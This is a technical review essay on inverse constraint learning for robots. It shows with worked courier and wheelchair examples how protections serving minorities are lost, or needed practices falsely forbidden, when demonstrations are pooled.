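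So the learned set depends on what the demonstrators were able to do as well as on what they wanted to avoid. A nimble robot that learns from a sluggish one will stay out of places where it would be safe. When a sluggish robot learns from a nimble one, the result depends on how it uses the set. The truck that learned from a car is in danger if it brakes only at the edge of the car's set. If it plans its whole route to avoid the set, it stays safe, though it is sometimes more cautious than necessary. A learned protection, such as a distance from pedestrians, may therefore reflect the demonstrators' brakes more than how much room pedestrians want.

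Qadri and colleagues propose recovering the true failures by learning a constraint from each of several kinds of vehicle and keeping only what all the constraints forbid. This works if everyone is avoiding the same failures. If one fleet of couriers ignored the ramp, the combined constraint would omit it too.

Real experts also skip safe states for reasons unrelated to safety. *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning* uses the learned forbidden set to train a safety filter, which overrides a controller that is about to do something dangerous. The method assumes that the expert follows a known controller except where safety requires otherwise. If the expert departs from that controller for another reason, the learner adds the skipped states to the forbidden set.

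### Two methods from 2026

Most of the neural methods let a policy try out forbidden behavior in a simulator while they learn. Zhang and colleagues avoid this. Besides the imagined better routes that they treat as examples of forbidden behavior, their method uses the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker conditions, a standard test of whether a solution is the best that its constraints allow. Each step of a demonstration gets a multiplier λ, which cannot be negative and must satisfy

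λ × c(s, a) = 0

where c is zero at the edge of what is permitted and negative inside it. The multiplier can be positive only at the edge. There, the pull toward more reward and the resistance of the constraint have to balance. Away from the edge, the reward and the vehicle's own dynamics have to account for the expert's choice.

When the researchers knew the general form of the constraint, a single demonstration was sometimes enough to learn it. On one simulated robot, the method placed a boundary at −2.98 when the true value was −3. On another, it placed the same boundary at −2.05, an error the researchers link to demonstrations that satisfied the conditions less well. When the form was unknown, they trained a neural network on 50,000 recorded steps by an expert. An earlier method had the same steps plus 200,000 more that could include violations. Across five simulated robots, the new method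 produced 34.6 to 96.8 percent fewer violations than the earlier one. On the four-legged robot with a blocked area, violating steps per 1,000-step episode fell from about 82 to 15.

All this assumes that the experts obey the constraint and perform as well as it allows, and that the same constraint applies to every demonstration. Training penalizes the network for marking anything an expert did as forbidden and for failing to mark higher-reward routes that an expert passed up. If one expert drives through a spot and another gives up reward to go around it, training penalizes the network whether or not it marks that spot as forbidden.

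In *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints*, Papadopoulos and Vouros (2026) do without an explicit constraint. Their method, SafeQIL, builds on Q-learning, in which an agent estimates the total future reward from each action in each state. A second network estimates how likely a state is to appear in the demonstrations. In familiar states, the agent learns from the task's reward. In unfamiliar states, it receives a penalty, and the method discourages it from estimating a higher value for any action than the demonstrator achieved in the most similar recorded state. SafeQIL thus treats unfamiliarity as a sign of danger, even for actions that the demonstrator had no reason to take.

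For each of four simulated tasks, they recorded 40 keyboard-controlled demonstrations that incurred no safety cost. In a task that involved navigating around hazards, SafeQIL had an average cost of 34.2, compared with 49.2 for an agent that ignored safety. The neural method from 2020 had a cost of 62.6, about the same as its learning algorithm without any constraint (61.0). SafeQIL's caution lowered its reward to 5.3, less than half of the human's 11.4. In the other three tasks, SafeQIL reduced the cost by 76 to 92 percent, but its average reward was negative in two of them.

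More demonstrations should have helped, but they often made things worse:

| Demonstrations | SafeQIL's cost, navigation | SafeQIL's cost, pushing an object |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 34.2 | 57.2 |
| 80 | 29.5 | 58.1 |
| 160 | 34.1 | 100.1 |
| 320 | 43.9 | 77.3 |

A Bayesian method from 2023 did even worse on the pushing task, where its cost rose from 55.8 with 40 demonstrations to 195.6 with 80. Results varied considerably between training runs, and each setting had only three runs. Papadopoulos and Vouros suspect, but did not separately test, that the demonstrator's habits drifted over days of recording, so the larger sets contained different responses to nearly identical situations. Methods that look for one boundary would then have drawn it too broadly or in the wrong place. If they are right, inconsistent habits were enough to impair learning even though every demonstration obeyed the same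 safety rules. Learning from demonstrators who follow different rules would be harder.

SafeQIL can't represent such differences because it pools all the demonstrations into one picture of what is familiar. Apart from a few methods that separate demonstrators by their constraints, existing methods usually assume that all demonstrators share the same ones. *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (2026) criticizes existing work for assuming a single type of expert with a known reward. Its own method sorts demonstrators into groups with different preferences, but all the groups still share one set of constraints. The method could learn that some couriers mind a longer walk more than others, but not that only some of them keep off the ramp.

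## How protections for minorities drop out of pooled demonstrations

A method that gives all couriers the same constraints must put the ramp off limits to all of them or to none. In the invented record of 100 stops, 90 couriers ignored the ramp and 10 kept it clear. A protection that so few people follow can drop out because somebody violated it or because the method averages over people who disagree. Even a protection that everyone follows can drop out if it matters in too few recordings or if the data do not record what it concerns. The courier figures are calculated from published formulas, not measured from real couriers.

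### One violation is enough

Scobee and Sastry warn that unless every demonstration respects a constraint perfectly, their algorithm may settle on a less restrictive set.

Given all 100 stops, the algorithm can prohibit only stopping at the fire exit, because couriers stopped in both of the other places. It adopts that prohibition and no others, so the robot is allowed to wait on the ramp.

The ten careful couriers do affect the record. With the exit forbidden, the model predicts about 67 stops on the ramp and 33 in the bay, whereas the record has 60 and 40. But 100 couriers who all gave no thought to blocking the ramp would produce 60 or fewer ramp stops about 10 percent of the time. The divergence between the model and the record is only about 0.01, so no further constraint could improve the fit enough to pass the threshold.

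A single stop on the ramp would have done as much damage as sixty. Suppose 99 percent of couriers never stop on the ramp and the other 1 percent stop there two times in three. The chance that 100 recorded stops include none on the ramp is about 51 percent. With 1,000 recorded stops, it is about 0.1 percent. More recordings remove prohibitions that people had obeyed only by chance, but here they also remove one that nearly everybody obeys on purpose.

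The fire exit is just as fragile in principle, since one courier who stopped there for half a minute would remove it from the list of candidates. But anyone inside a building might need its fire exit, so couriers are more likely to all avoid stopping there. The unanimity requirement lets the courier who cares least about a protection remove it, and this is more likely to happen to a protection that serves only a minority.

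One remedy is to learn only from rule-abiding demonstrations, but the result depends on who defines success. A delivery company would probably count a stop as successful if the parcel arrived, and by that standard all sixty stops on the ramp would qualify.

The recent paper *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* sorts demonstrators by their preferences, but its method still treats a state as possibly prohibited only if no demonstrator in any group visited it. The paper lists as a limitation that the method cannot infer rules that experts occasionally break, such as a speed limit. A single courier on the ramp would therefore prevent the method from inferring, for any group, that the ramp is off limits.

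The same problem arises in separate research on software agents that must work out the norms of a society they join. *Norm Identification through Plan Recognition* (Oren and Meneguzzi, 2020) compares the plan an agent followed with other plans that would have reached the same goal, and treats whatever appears only in the alternatives as a possible prohibition. In the basic version of the method, anything an agent does even once is permanently listed as not prohibited.

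### Averaging over people who disagree

Oren and Meneguzzi also describe an extension that tolerates violations. It counts how often agents passed up an action that an alternative plan included, and how often they took it. It keeps the prohibition if the ratio of avoidance to use exceeds a threshold the user chooses. They had not yet evaluated the extension in detail.

In the couriers' record, the ratio of avoidance to use for the ramp is 40 to 60. With a threshold of 1, the ramp would be protected if avoidance were more common than use, which would require more than 25 percent of couriers to be careful. With a threshold of 19, use would have to occur in fewer than one case in twenty, which would require more than 92.5 percent of couriers to be careful.

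These counts take no account of temptation. A careless courier who happens to choose the bay adds as much support for the protection as a careful one. A probabilistic model can correct for this. Suppose that people who accept the protection still stop on the ramp 5 percent of the time, through haste or inattention. With the exit already forbidden, the learner compares two explanations of a record with k ramp stops:

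probability if the ramp is protected: 0.05^k × 0.95^(100 − k)

probability if the ramp is open: (2/3)^k × (1/3)^(100 − k)

Each stop on the ramp favors the hypothesis that the ramp is open by a factor of 13.3, and each stop in the bay favors the hypothesis that the ramp is protected by a factor of 2.85. One ramp stop therefore cancels about two and a half bay stops, so the protected hypothesis fits the stops better only if at most 28 of the 100 are on the ramp. Careless couriers stop there two-thirds of the time, so at least about 57 percent of couriers must be careful for that hypothesis to fit better.

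The exact figure depends on the slip rate that the engineer assumes:

| Assumed slip rate | Most ramp stops in 100 that still favor the protection | Share of couriers who must be careful |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 14 | 78% |
| 1% | 20 | 69% |
| 5% | 28 | 57% |
| 10% | 34 | 48% |
| 20% | 42 | 37% |

The last column assumes that careful couriers never slip. If the learner also requires the usual gain of 0.1, the limit at a 5 percent slip rate falls to 26 ramp stops and the required share rises to 61 percent. Allowing a higher slip rate helps, but not enough to recover the ramp protection from the original record. Sixty ramp stops would favor the protection only at a slip rate above about 53 percent, which is too high for the rule to protect much, since people would break it more often than they kept it.

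The robot learns either a complete ban on waiting on the ramp or no ban at all. If 65 of 100 couriers are careful, it learns the ban and behaves better than the couriers, who between them would have stopped there about 23 times. If 50 are careful, it learns that waiting there is allowed.

A soft constraint, like those Gaurav and colleagues learn, gives a proportional result instead. The robot receives a budget that lets it wait on the ramp at 60 percent of its stops, as the couriers did. This is some improvement, because a robot that maximized only the nominal reward would always choose one of the two convenient places. But if a wheelchair user met such a robot at five entrances in a row, and each robot chose independently, all five ramps would be clear about 1 percent of the time. Even with ninety careful couriers and ten careless ones, the robot could block the ramp at one stop in fifteen.

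The neural method that scores actions between 0 and 1 would preserve some of the disagreement. Ignoring regularization, the scores that best fit the record are 1 for the bay, 0 for the exit and 0.75 for the ramp, which reflects the ten careful couriers. An engineer who treated every score above one-half as permissible would lose this information. The ramp's score would fall below one-half only if more than a quarter of the couriers were careful.

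The required share ranges from a quarter to more than nine-tenths, depending on the method and its settings. These figures would be the same even if the ramp were the only way into a dialysis clinic, because they don't depend on how much people need the ramp.

### Protections that matter in few recordings

Now suppose that every courier keeps ramps clear, but only one recorded stop in a hundred is at a building with a ramp. At those stops, forbidding couriers to block the ramp brings a gain of 1.10, as it did with the ten careful couriers. Averaged over all recorded stops, the gain is 0.01 × 1.10, or 0.011, which is below the threshold of 0.1. About 9 percent of the stops would have to be at buildings with ramps for the learner to adopt the prohibition.

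Recording more stops at the same mix of buildings strengthens the evidence but leaves the average gain unchanged. A thousand recordings would include about ten stops at buildings with ramps. The confidence formula of Stocking and colleagues, applied to those ten stops, raises an initial suspicion of 10 percent to 99.98 percent. The threshold still excludes the ramp because it applies to the average gain.

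*Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* tests thresholds of 0.01, 0.05, 0.5 and 2. The highest gave the fewest false prohibitions, but according to the paper, too high a threshold misses real constraints. At a threshold of 2, the robot would be free to use the ramp even if every building had one and every courier avoided it, because 1.10 is less than 2. At 0.01, the learner would barely protect a ramp that appeared in one recording in a hundred, and it would also learn more false prohibitions.

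Rarity also makes violations harder to work around. Suppose the couriers visit fifty buildings with ramps, two couriers to each, and one courier in ten is careless. A general rule against stopping on ramps almost certainly fails the unanimity test, because the chance that none of the 100 stops is on a ramp is only about 0.1 percent. If the learner instead treated each ramp as a separate location, about 87 percent of the ramps would have no violations. But each ramp appears in only 2 percent of the recordings, so its gain is 0.022 and the threshold excludes it. The engineer could run the inference separately for each building, but each result would then depend on only two couriers and would not cover a fifty-first building.

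A learner can also detect a protection despite either difficulty alone but miss it when both occur together. In the model with a 5 percent slip rate and a threshold of 0.1, if ramps appear in one recording in ten and nobody stops on them, the average gain is 0.105, just above the threshold. If ramps appear in every recording and 80 percent of couriers are careful, the gain is 0.56, well above it. But if ramps appear in one recording in ten and 80 percent of couriers are careful, the gain is only 0.056, and the learner misses the protection.

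Some situations never appear in the demonstrations. One that occurs once in a thousand episodes has a 37 percent chance of being absent from 1,000 demonstrations. A 95 percent chance of recording it even once requires about 3,000 demonstrations, and one example may not be enough to learn from. People in wheelchairs are about this rare in nuScenes, a large collection of annotated driving recordings. Its data card lists 503 boxes drawn around wheelchairs, or 0.04 percent of all boxes, compared with 208,240 around adult pedestrians. Annotators draw a new box around the same person in frame after frame, so there are even fewer separate encounters. A model trained on these recordings would have only those encounters from which to learn a rule about how drivers should treat wheelchair users.

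Learners that accumulate evidence for each rule can be better at learning rules that are rarely demonstrated. In *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction*, Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan (2024) simulated agents that gathered apples beside a river that had to be kept clean. Three experienced agents followed five norms, some of which applied only to cleaners or only to farmers. A newcomer watched them and updated the probability of each of 68 possible norms. It learned most of the five within 300 steps, although the agents only occasionally had a chance to follow some of them, such as the cleaner's duty to clean the river when it got dirty.

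The exception was the farmer's duty to pay the cleaner. The farmer had to chase the cleaner to pay it, and often failed to catch up. After 300 steps, the newcomer's confidence in this norm averaged only 0.4, and the newcomer often concluded that the duty didn't exist. A courier who wanted to keep a ramp clear but found the bay full would give a similarly misleading impression.

In another experiment, Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan replaced agents with newcomers as they reached the end of their lives. The norm against eating too many apples, which bound everyone, survived even when agents lived for only 50 steps, but the duties tied to a role died out even with lifetimes of 600 steps. A new cleaner had only one other cleaner to learn from. The researchers also suspect that agents abandoned duties halfway through because they resampled which norms to follow every ten steps, which gave others less to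 observe. The parallel with minority protections is imperfect, because these duties bind a few agents, whereas a protection for a minority binds everyone else. Still, the result suggests that a rule with few visible followers is at particular risk when each generation learns from the last. A fleet of robots that learned from the 100 couriers, and then supplied the recordings for its successors, would use the ramp at 67 percent of its stops under the maximum entropy model, leaving no trace of the ten careful couriers.

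### Distinctions missing from the data

If the data record a robot's coordinates but not whether a place is a ramp, the learner may forbid only that particular spot. It cannot form a rule about ramps that would apply in other buildings.

The missing distinction can also hide a protection that everyone observes. Suppose 50 careful couriers deliver to buildings with a ramp at the door, and another 50 deliver to buildings with ordinary pavement there. The data record only whether each courier waited at the door or in the bay. No one waits at a door with a ramp, but the couriers at the other buildings have no reason to avoid the door, so about 33 of them wait there. The pooled record then has about 33 stops at the door and 67 in the bay.

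A learner that requires unanimity classifies waiting at the door as permissible. So does a learner that allows a 5 percent slip rate, because 33 stops exceed its limit of 28. A soft constraint sets a budget of 33 percent, which the robot can use up at buildings with ramps. All three methods lose the protection even though all 100 couriers kept every ramp clear, so recruiting more considerate couriers would not help.

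The people a protection serves may be missing from the data in the same way. *PMMA* (2026), which presents a dataset of people using mobility aids outdoors, observes that widely used driving datasets mainly label general categories such as pedestrians, cars and cyclists. They do not distinguish pedestrians who use mobility aids from other pedestrians. The nuScenes dataset does label wheelchairs, but its standard detection and tracking challenges omit that category.

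Suppose that drivers always leave at least two meters when they pass a wheelchair user and at least one meter when they pass anyone else. If both groups are labeled only as pedestrians, a single minimum distance has to fit every recording, so it can't exceed one meter. The robot then learns that it may pass wheelchair users at one meter, half the minimum that drivers gave them. Drivers left more room because they saw the wheelchair, but the data show only that the distance varied.

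An engineer can fix this by adding a feature, if someone realizes it matters. A wheelchair user would probably ask to include ramps. An engineer who had never needed a ramp might not think of it, and the model could still predict most of the couriers' behavior quite well without that feature.

### When majority conduct protects minorities

The loss is not inevitable. People often respect protections they do not need, and a learner can pick up those protections from their demonstrations. Interests also overlap, since someone with a loaded hand truck or a stroller needs a ramp too. A courier who has struggled with a curb may keep ramps clear for that reason alone. Fines can lead an indifferent courier to do the same, and a learner can pick up the prohibition whatever the courier's motive.

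Pooling can also work in a minority's favor. At a 5 percent slip rate, more than 40 percent of couriers can be careless and the robot will still learn to keep off the ramp altogether. Copying the couriers' behavior directly would reproduce their lapses, but inferring the rule from their pooled demonstrations can remove those lapses if enough couriers are careful.

Developers can also choose their demonstrators. In the earlier example, ten couriers who always kept the ramp clear were enough to teach the rule. If a company trained 100 couriers until each had a one-in-a-thousand chance of stopping on the ramp, their record would pass the unanimity test about 90 percent of the time. This is realistic for a commercial robot, since the developer often pays for the demonstrations anyway. It works best if the developer keeps the trained couriers' recordings separate from the rest. At a 5 percent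 slip rate, 109 of these recordings would have to be added to the original 100 stops before the combined data began to favor the protection.

This addresses violations well and rarity in part, because a developer can send trained couriers to buildings with ramps. It helps less with missing features. Someone also has to know about the protection in advance to train people to observe it or to recognize those who already do. A developer who knows about it could write the rule down, although demonstrations might still supply useful detail, such as how far from a ramp a robot has to stand for a wheelchair to turn.

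How well majorities protect minorities therefore depends on the protection. Keeping a fire exit clear takes a courier little effort, and the risk of blocking it is obvious. Keeping a ramp clear may mean a longer walk at every delivery, and the courier may have driven off before anyone needs the ramp. Protections are most likely to survive pooling if they are easy for the majority to follow, enforced, or useful to the majority as well.

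### What experiments have measured

No published experiment appears to measure how often inverse constraint learning loses a protection that only a minority of demonstrators observe. *Benchmarking Constraint Inference in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2022) reports the closest test. Simulated robots were trained to respect a limit on where they could go, and some were then made to act at random while demonstrations were recorded, so that 20, 50 or 80 percent of the trajectories contained violations. Four learning methods were then used to try to recover the limit from these recordings.

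The more violations the demonstrations contained, the more often the trained robots broke the limit, and the less reward they earned before breaking it. Two methods, one based on a classifier and the other on adversarial imitation, were especially vulnerable. The neural version of the maximum entropy method was affected least, but it too performed significantly worse when 80 percent of the trajectories contained violations. This is some evidence that neural methods degrade gradually, whereas the original algorithm would drop the constraint at the first violation.

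The benchmark is weaker evidence about minorities. Its violations came from random actions, which take a robot off course in many directions and often earn no reward. Careless couriers violate the rule because the ramp is convenient, which is what the nominal reward predicts for people who have no such rule. A learner could treat a random boundary crossing as noise, but it has no such reason to discount sixty couriers whose behavior fits the nominal reward. The benchmark may therefore understate the difficulty of learning from a majority that follows different norms.

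The methods in the benchmark also missed constraints when every demonstration complied. In one task, a pendulum earned more reward on its left side but was not allowed to go too far left. The best of the four methods still crossed the limit in 39 percent of test runs. For a simulated swimmer, the lowest rate was 42 percent. To ensure that every demonstration complied, the researchers left out any recording that broke the limit they had set.

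A direct test would need two groups of demonstrators with the same goals, only one of which observes a certain protective constraint. Researchers could vary the size of the group that observes it, how often the constraint matters and whether the data contain the relevant feature, then count how often each method fails to learn the constraint. The simulators and algorithms already exist, so the experiment would not be hard to run.

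## How permissible minority practices come to be forbidden

A false prohibition can arise even when the demonstrators have done nothing wrong and just have no use for a practice. If only a small minority needs the practice, the recordings may well not include it.

### The best fit forbids everything else

In Scobee and Sastry's model, if any set of state-action pairs can be a constraint, the best-fitting constraint always forbids every pair that nobody demonstrated.

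Their 9-by-9 grid has 81 cells and eight possible moves, or 648 cell-move pairs if every move is available in every cell. Suppose the grid had no obstacles and one demonstrator walked straight along the bottom row in eight moves. The best-fitting constraint would forbid the other 640 pairs, because the model would then predict the recorded walk with certainty. Every other route across the grid would be forbidden.

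Scobee and Sastry use a step-by-step algorithm with a stopping threshold to avoid this result, and they discuss two alternatives. An engineer can limit the learner to a library of plausible constraints. The engineer can also penalize a constraint for the number of single states, actions or features it rules out, but 648 pairs can form about 10^195 different sets, too many to compare.

These restraints limit how much the learner forbids, regardless of who needs the forbidden action. A size penalty is the same for a cell that nobody will ever want to enter as for the only cell a wheelchair can pass through. A library could make this problem worse, since most engineers would find a rule such as "stay out of the road" plausible.

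As the learner saw more demonstrations on the grid, a smaller share of the constraints it adopted were false, averaged over ten random draws of demonstrations. More demonstrations could help there because the demonstrators crossed open cells about as often as the learner's model predicted.

### Learning from permitted and unlabeled examples

Another approach treats the problem as one of missing labels. Everything the demonstrators did is permissible, while the better-paying routes that the learner finds for itself mix permissible and forbidden states without saying which are which. Statisticians call this positive-unlabeled learning. Peng and Billard (2024), in *Learning Constraint Network from Demonstrations via Positive-Unlabeled Learning with Memory Replay*, applied it to constraints with the formula

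P(demonstrated | s) = f × P(permissible | s)

The left side is the probability that a visit to state s in the combined data came from a demonstrator rather than from the learner's own policy. The constant f is that probability for states known to be permissible. A network estimates the left side, and the learner forbids a state when the estimate is at most f/2.

The formula holds only if f is the same for every permissible state, which requires demonstrators and learner to divide their time among those states in similar proportions. A practice that only a minority needs breaks this assumption. Peng and Billard set the cutoff at 0.2 in two of their three experiments. Suppose the learner's policy entered the road 30 times and wheelchair users entered it five times, once in each of five recordings. Demonstrators would account for only 14 percent of the visits, which is below the cutoff, so the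 learner would forbid the road.

*Positive-Unlabeled Constraint Learning for Inferring Nonlinear Continuous Constraints Functions from Expert Demonstrations* (Peng and Billard, 2024) drops this assumption. Its method measures how far each state on the learner's higher-reward routes lies from the nearest demonstrated states. It treats states beyond a user-set cutoff distance as examples of forbidden behavior, adds them to a memory of earlier examples, and trains a classifier to separate them from the demonstrations. If the cutoff is zero, the method forbids nearly every state that no demonstration visited.

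In one test of learning constraints from demonstrations, a simulated robot arm had to reach a target without touching tall cylinders. Two versions of the method, which planned the arm's movements differently, used ten demonstrations to learn which space was forbidden. They found 94.2 and 99.9 percent of the truly forbidden space, but 52.4 and 57.9 percent of the space they marked as forbidden was actually permissible. The arm broke the true constraint on fewer than 1 percent of steps, so a developer who checked only for violations would have concluded that the learned constraint was nearly perfect.

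The excess prohibition did little harm in that task because the arm could still reach its target, but it would matter more to someone whose only route it blocked.

### A wheelchair user in the road

Suppose a manufacturer trains a self-driving wheelchair on recordings of 100 pedestrians. At one corner the curb has no ramp. The pedestrians step down and carry on, but a wheelchair user has to roll along the edge of the road to the next driveway, which none of the pedestrians does.

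As with the distant ramp, the absence of pedestrians from the road leads to a prohibition only if the nominal reward predicts that they would otherwise choose to walk there. Suppose the manufacturer assumes, as researchers often do, that pedestrians want the shortest route, and the road is shorter than the sidewalk. The model gives the road a weight of 3 and the sidewalk a weight of 7, so it predicts that 30 percent of pedestrians will take the road. But pedestrians dislike walking beside traffic, and a model that accounted for this might give the road a weight of only 0.05.

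| Nominal reward | Expected share in the road | Gain from forbidding the road | Confidence after 10 pedestrians | Confidence after 100 pedestrians |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest route | 30% | 0.36 | 80% | over 99.99% |
| Shortest route, with dislike of traffic | 0.7% | 0.007 | 11% | 18% |

The last two columns use a 10 percent prior probability that the road is off limits. With the first reward, the gain is well above the usual threshold of 0.1, and the learner forbids the road. With the second reward, the learner does not forbid the road, although the recordings are the same.

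An accurate reward helps the minority because a practice can remain permitted even if no one demonstrates it. With an inaccurate reward, recording more pedestrians only strengthens the learner's mistaken inference. The opposite happened on the grid, where the demonstrators behaved as the model assumed.

Once the road is off limits, the wheelchair has no permitted way past the corner. The pedestrians could easily follow the supposed rule because they could step off a curb. Qadri and colleagues acknowledge a similar problem when constraints learned from one vehicle are applied to another, which may be unable to complete its task without breaking them.

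The proof by Zhang and colleagues that a route with a higher reward must break a rule also assumes that the reward is correct. Even with the exact reward, their method sometimes treated permissible routes as forbidden. On a simulated hopping robot, about 8 percent of the routes it used as examples of forbidden behavior contained no violation, and about a quarter of the individual states on the selected routes were permissible.

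They also replaced the exact reward with a neural network trained to predict it. Violations rose on all five robots, on one from about 15 to 89 steps per thousand. Also training the network to match the slope of the true reward lowered that figure to 67, but an engineer guessing what pedestrians want has no true slope to match. The experiment counted violations, not false prohibitions, so it supports only the general point that errors in the reward become errors in the constraint.

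### Several tasks under one constraint

The most direct remedy is to record people doing more things. Kim and colleagues develop this idea as a game between two parts of a program. The policy player looks for the behavior that earns the most reward under the current constraint. The constraint player then looks for a constraint that penalizes this behavior as much as possible compared with the expert's. With J again standing for an average total, the game seeks a policy π that

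maximizes J(π, r) subject to J(π, c) ≤ J(expert, c) for every candidate constraint c

The policy should earn as much reward as it can while being at least as safe as the expert, whichever candidate constraint is the real one. To train the policy, the program subtracts a multiple of the cost from the reward and raises that multiple for as long as the policy exceeds the limit. The constraint player considers all the policies produced so far, not just the latest, so that it doesn't alternate between two constraints indefinitely.

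Kim and colleagues prove that, after enough rounds, at least one of the learned constraints yields a policy that earns at least as much reward as the expert and violates the true constraint at most slightly more. The proof covers the policy's performance on that task, not whether the learned constraint is correct. A constraint learned from a single task may be far too broad.

Programmers commonly add some randomness when training such policies, so the policy occasionally visits every state it can reach, while the expert visits only a few. The constraint player can separate the policy from the expert by forbidding every state the expert skipped, whether or not it is dangerous. For example, someone making toast has no reason to open the dishwasher, so a robot that learned only from toast-making could end up barred from opening it. Nobody would notice the problem until they asked the robot to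 do the dishes.

In the multi-task version, each task has its own reward, but all tasks share the same constraint and the same physics. The program first discards every candidate constraint that any of the experts violates. It then trains one policy per task and chooses the remaining constraint that maximizes

Σₖ [J(πₖ, c) − J(expertₖ, c)]

where k numbers the tasks. An expert who does the dishes rules out the ban on opening the dishwasher. Breaking plates stays forbidden if the policies break them and none of the experts do.

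The number of tasks needed depends on the goal. Kim and colleagues can guarantee identifying the exact constraint only with as many distinct expert policies as there are state-action pairs, which would be 648 on the grid. Each expert must also be optimal and give up some reward because of the constraint. They consider this unrealistic, so they prove a weaker result. If enough tasks are drawn at random from a fixed distribution, the learned constraint gives good reward and safety on average over new tasks from that distribution.

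A guarantee about the average over tasks protects minorities only weakly. The reward at each step lies between −1 and 1, so failing completely at a task of T steps reduces its total reward by at most 2T. If one task in 200 requires a wheelchair user to enter the road, failing every such task lowers the average by at most 0.01T. The theorem allows a shortfall of 2εT, where ε is the chosen margin of error, so an ε of 0.005 is enough to allow all of these failures.

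### What the experiments recovered

Kim and colleagues first tested the single-task method on a simulated four-legged robot, using 20 demonstrations for each of two constraints, a speed limit and a requirement to stay on one side of a line. They compared it with an adapted version of Chou and colleagues' method. They had replaced that method's random sampling of better routes because it would be impractical for routes of a thousand steps or more.

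| Constraint | Method | Error in the learned constraint | Reward compared with the expert | Violation cost compared with the expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position | Kim and colleagues | 0.000 | +72 | −134 |
| Position | Chou and colleagues, adapted | 0.311 | −385 | +1,958 |
| Speed | Kim and colleagues | 0.006 | +47 | +22 |
| Speed | Chou and colleagues, adapted | 0.246 | +28 | +135 |

The learner recovered the constraint almost perfectly partly because the researchers specified in advance which quantity mattered and that the constraint was a simple linear function of it, which left little room for false prohibitions. When they added random noise to the expert's actions, the learner no longer recovered the constraint exactly, though its policy still earned more reward than the expert and was about as safe.

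In the second experiment, a robot had to cross a maze from one of two starting points to one of ten goals, and each goal counted as a separate task. The robot could walk through walls but incurred a penalty for every step inside one. A network trained on a single task inferred nonexistent walls that would have blocked more than half of the ten tasks. Training ten networks separately and combining them, either by averaging their outputs or by taking the highest, also failed. One network trained on all ten tasks together approximately recovered the layout, and the policies matched the experts' reward and safety after a single round.

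This is good evidence that variety reduces false prohibitions, but the maze varied only the destination. All ten experts had the same body and were blocked by the same walls. By the paper's definition, a wheelchair user and a pedestrian going to the same shop are doing the same task, so a developer could record trips to a hundred destinations without including any wheelchair users. Including experts with different preferences does not guarantee coverage either. *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* used experts who preferred different terrain, and its method still marked permissible squares as forbidden when neither group had visited them.

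### What more demonstrators can and cannot change

If a method applies the hard rule that no demonstration may violate a constraint, one recording of a wheelchair user in the road is enough to remove a false ban on being there, however many pedestrians stayed on the sidewalk. But a random sample may not include such a recording. If one trip in 200 past the corner is by wheelchair, 100 randomly chosen trips have a 61 percent chance of including none, and it takes about 600 trips to reduce that chance to 5 percent. An engineer cleaning the data might also mistake a person in the road for an error and delete the recording.

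Neural methods are less likely to permit behavior that only one demonstrator shows. Kim and colleagues describe discarding violated constraints as a strict first step, but in their experiments they trained the network to give low values to states the experts visited and high values to states the learner visited. A state that one expert crosses briefly could still be forbidden if the learner's policies go there often.

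New demonstrators can also strengthen the evidence for a constraint that everyone respects, if they have more reason to break it. Furniture movers who all keep a fire exit clear, even though it would be the handiest place to leave a cart, provide better evidence that blocking it is prohibited than couriers who never needed to stop there.

Under the hard rule, new demonstrators cannot bring back a constraint that somebody has already violated. Each added recording either shortens the list of possible constraints or leaves it unchanged. The 60 courier stops on the ramp would rule out a constraint against stopping there even if the developer added a thousand recordings of people who kept the ramp clear. To restore that constraint, the developer would have to remove the courier stops from the data or no longer treat all the demonstrators as subject to the same constraints.

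Adding recordings of wheelchair users can even remove a useful protection. Wheelchair users travel over the ramp, so if the candidate constraint forbids being on it, the first such recording eliminates that constraint, even if every courier had respected it. A constraint against stopping on the ramp would last until a wheelchair user paused there to wait for a door to open. Similarly, a recording of a wheelchair user on the road removes the constraint against using the road for delivery robots too, even though they may have no good reason to be there.

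A rule that protects wheelchair users governs what other people do, so a wheelchair user's own route cannot show how much room a driver should leave when passing, or that a courier should park somewhere else. The route may mostly show how the person copes with obstacles. Suppose ten wheelchair users take a long detour to avoid the corner without a ramp. A wheelchair trained only on their routes could learn to treat the corner as off limits, just as the robot learned from ten careful couriers to keep off the ramp. If the city later built a ramp there, the wheelchair would keep taking the detour.

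## Separating demonstrators who follow different constraints

A learner could sort the 100 couriers into types and infer a constraint for each type, instead of giving them all the same one. The fire exit would then be off limits to everyone, and the ramp would be off limits only to the ten careful couriers. But nobody labels the recordings by type, so the learner has to infer both which couriers belong to each type and what that type avoids.

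Liu and colleagues distinguish demonstrators who follow different constraints from those who share a constraint but have different goals, and from those who act at the same time and respond to one another. Their survey describes only one method for the first case.

### A constraint for each type

*Multi-Modal Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning from a Mixture of Demonstrations* (Qiao, Liu and colleagues, 2023) introduced a method called MMICRL. MMICRL assumes that all the demonstrators pursue the same reward and behave differently because their constraints differ. The engineer supplies the demonstrations, the reward and the number of types of demonstrator to look for. The program then repeatedly sorts the demonstrations by type, infers constraints and trains policies.

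To sort the demonstrations, it uses a density estimator, a neural network that estimates how often each type would be in a given state and take a given action there. Multiplying these estimates along a trajectory ξ shows how typical the whole trajectory is of type z. The probability that ξ came from that type is

P(z | ξ) = Π p(s, a | z) / Σ Π p(s, a | z′)

where the products run over the steps of the trajectory and the sum runs over all types z′. The program assigns each trajectory to its most probable type. The formula treats all types as equally common beforehand, which matters if one of them is a small minority.

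Some earlier methods for mixed demonstrations classified single steps, which is unreliable because different types of demonstrator often do the same thing. A careful courier and a careless one may drive, park and unload alike, and differ only in where they wait. Whole trajectories contain more evidence, and a theorem supports using them, since it shows that no two policies produce the same overall frequencies of states and actions. However, a short trajectory is only a small sample of those frequencies.

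Next, for each type, the program trains a network that scores actions between 0 and 1, much like the neural method from 2020. Unlike that method, it compares the behavior of each type's policy only with the demonstrations assigned to that type. A careless courier's stop on the ramp therefore no longer raises the ramp's score for the careful couriers, provided the program has sorted the two correctly.

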